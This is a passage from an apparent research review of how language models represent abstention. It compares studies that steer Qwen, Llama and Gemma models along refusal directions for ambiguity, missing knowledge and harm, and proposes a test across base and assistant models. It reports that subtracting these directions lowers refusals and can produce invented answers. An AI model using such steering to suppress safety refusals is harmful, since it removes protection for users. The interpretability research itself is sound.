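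The objection about contaminated pre-training applies to abstention too. If a recent base model was trained on many transcripts of assistants saying they have no information about a person, the link between an unfamiliar name and "I don't know" may have formed before post-training began. The Gemma 2 entity features that steer the chat model would then still come from the base model, but they wouldn't show that predicting ordinary text had created the mechanism. The base version of Llama 3.1 abstained on nearly half of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, but no one knows how much of that is due to text from earlier chatbots in its training data.

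### Whether different kinds of abstention share a direction

Evidence about safety refusal would be more relevant to "I don't know" if both used the same internal mechanism. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested whether Wen and colleagues' three causes of abstention share a mechanism: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. They calculated a difference-of-means direction for each cause. Their main concern was that such a direction reflects every difference between the two sets of prompts, including topic and style, so they built matched pairs that differ only in the reason to abstain.

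A language model took questions from existing datasets and replaced one phrase in each with another that reversed whether the question should be answered. In one ambiguity pair, the first question asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the second omits the year. In a missing-knowledge pair, one question asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the other asks about an invented novel. In the harm pairs, a harmful request and a harmless one differ only in the replaced phrase. Itai and colleagues used 64 pairs to calculate each direction and 128 others to test it.

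In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding a direction generally raised abstention of the matching kind, and subtracting it lowered abstention. Adding the harm direction couldn't raise refusals of harmful requests because the model already declined all of them. Random directions had no clear effect, and directions from unmatched datasets had smaller effects than those from matched pairs. Adding any of the three abstention directions also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered. The directions therefore seem to affect how readily the model abstains, with no sign that they make it better at choosing when to abstain. Steering also worked in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at lower strengths because its hidden states differ less between the two sides of a pair.

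Changing the missing-knowledge or harm direction affected all three kinds of abstention. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention for missing knowledge but barely affected abstention on harmful requests. In one example, Qwen3-4B initially said it didn't recall a character called Susie Trenton in a real film. When the harm direction was subtracted, it named an invented actress in the role.

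Despite these effects, the three directions overlapped little. At the layers where each worked best in Qwen3-4B, the cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably not just chance. But even the largest cosine, 0.19, means that one direction accounts for less than 4 per cent of the squared length of the other.

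Two other studies found much more overlap, and their methods probably explain a good part of the difference.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared missing knowledge with harm in three instruction-tuned models (which they sometimes call "base") and in versions they had trained further to refuse. The cosine peaked between 0.70 and 0.79. They add that 92 to 95 per cent of the length of each direction lies along a common one, but this figure follows from the cosine. For two directions of unit length with cosine *c*, the projection onto the line midway between them is

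$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

which is 0.71 even for directions at right angles.

Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models declined, paired with versions that all six answered, so their directions were bound to include any activity that precedes an apology. Their questions about missing knowledge also shared templates with the sensitive ones. For example, one template asks for the phone number of a person who is either invented or real. A model might decline to look up an invented person for privacy reasons, without detecting that the person doesn't exist.

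In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusal directions for 11 categories of prompt in Gemma-2-9B, including incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. They computed most of the directions by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts, so any peculiarity of that pool would make the directions look more alike. Using sparse autoencoders, they also found a core of features active in many kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind.

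| Study | Kinds of abstention compared | How the prompts were contrasted | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguity, missing knowledge, harm | Matched by wording, whatever the model does | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| Joad and colleagues | 11 categories, mostly without missing facts | Mostly against one shared harmless pool | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge, harm | Matched by wording and by what the models do | 0.70 to 0.79 |

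Different kinds of abstention plausibly share the act of declining more than the reason for it. Son and colleagues found that the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the remainder separates words about availability from words about law and privacy. Their probe trained on safety refusals also detected missing-knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on missing-knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. This gap would make sense if the second probe relied more on signs of unfamiliarity, which don't help detect harmful requests.

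A direction that seems to represent missing knowledge may reflect the act of declining more than the lack of knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined such a direction in Qwen3-1.7B, whose refusals nearly always open with a remark about its knowledge cutoff. The probe mainly detected that this opening was coming. The plain difference of means gave a different direction because it picked up the topic of the questions and how recent the events were. Matched pairs reduce that problem, but a direction taken from the last token of a prompt can still reflect the first words of the reply.

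The refusal results therefore apply only partly to "I don't know" responses. If post-training changed how Llama declines requests, it probably also affected how Llama abstains when it lacks knowledge. But the base model's internal signal that a question is unfamiliar could have stayed the same, as its truthfulness direction did.

### The missing comparison

Itai and colleagues didn't test base models, but their matched pairs would suit the stricter test suggested earlier, in which a direction from the base model is applied to the assistant. Their pairs depend on what a question contains, so a direction can be calculated even in a base model that never says "I don't know". One could calculate the missing-knowledge direction in a base model and at every later stage of the same training recipe, using the same plain prompt, layer and token position each time. Scaling every vector to the same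 length would avoid the problem of unequal doses in the refusal experiments. The test would then show whether the base model's direction changes the assistant's abstention as much as the assistant's own direction does.

If the direction that separates known from unknown names in the base model also affects the assistant's behaviour, that supports the view that post-training repurposes the base model's representation. If the direction still separates the names in the assistant but doesn't affect its behaviour, that behaviour depends on something else. If the direction no longer separates them, but a new probe trained on the assistant does, that would be the best evidence so far that post-training rewrites the representation.

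As a control, the pairs should include real but obscure names that the model knows something about, since otherwise the direction might only detect rare words. The pre-training data should also be public, as they are for the OLMo models, so that researchers can search them for conversations with earlier assistants. It would be even better to pre-train two copies of a model, one of them on data with all such conversations removed, and give both the same abstention training, though this would be affordable only at a small scale.
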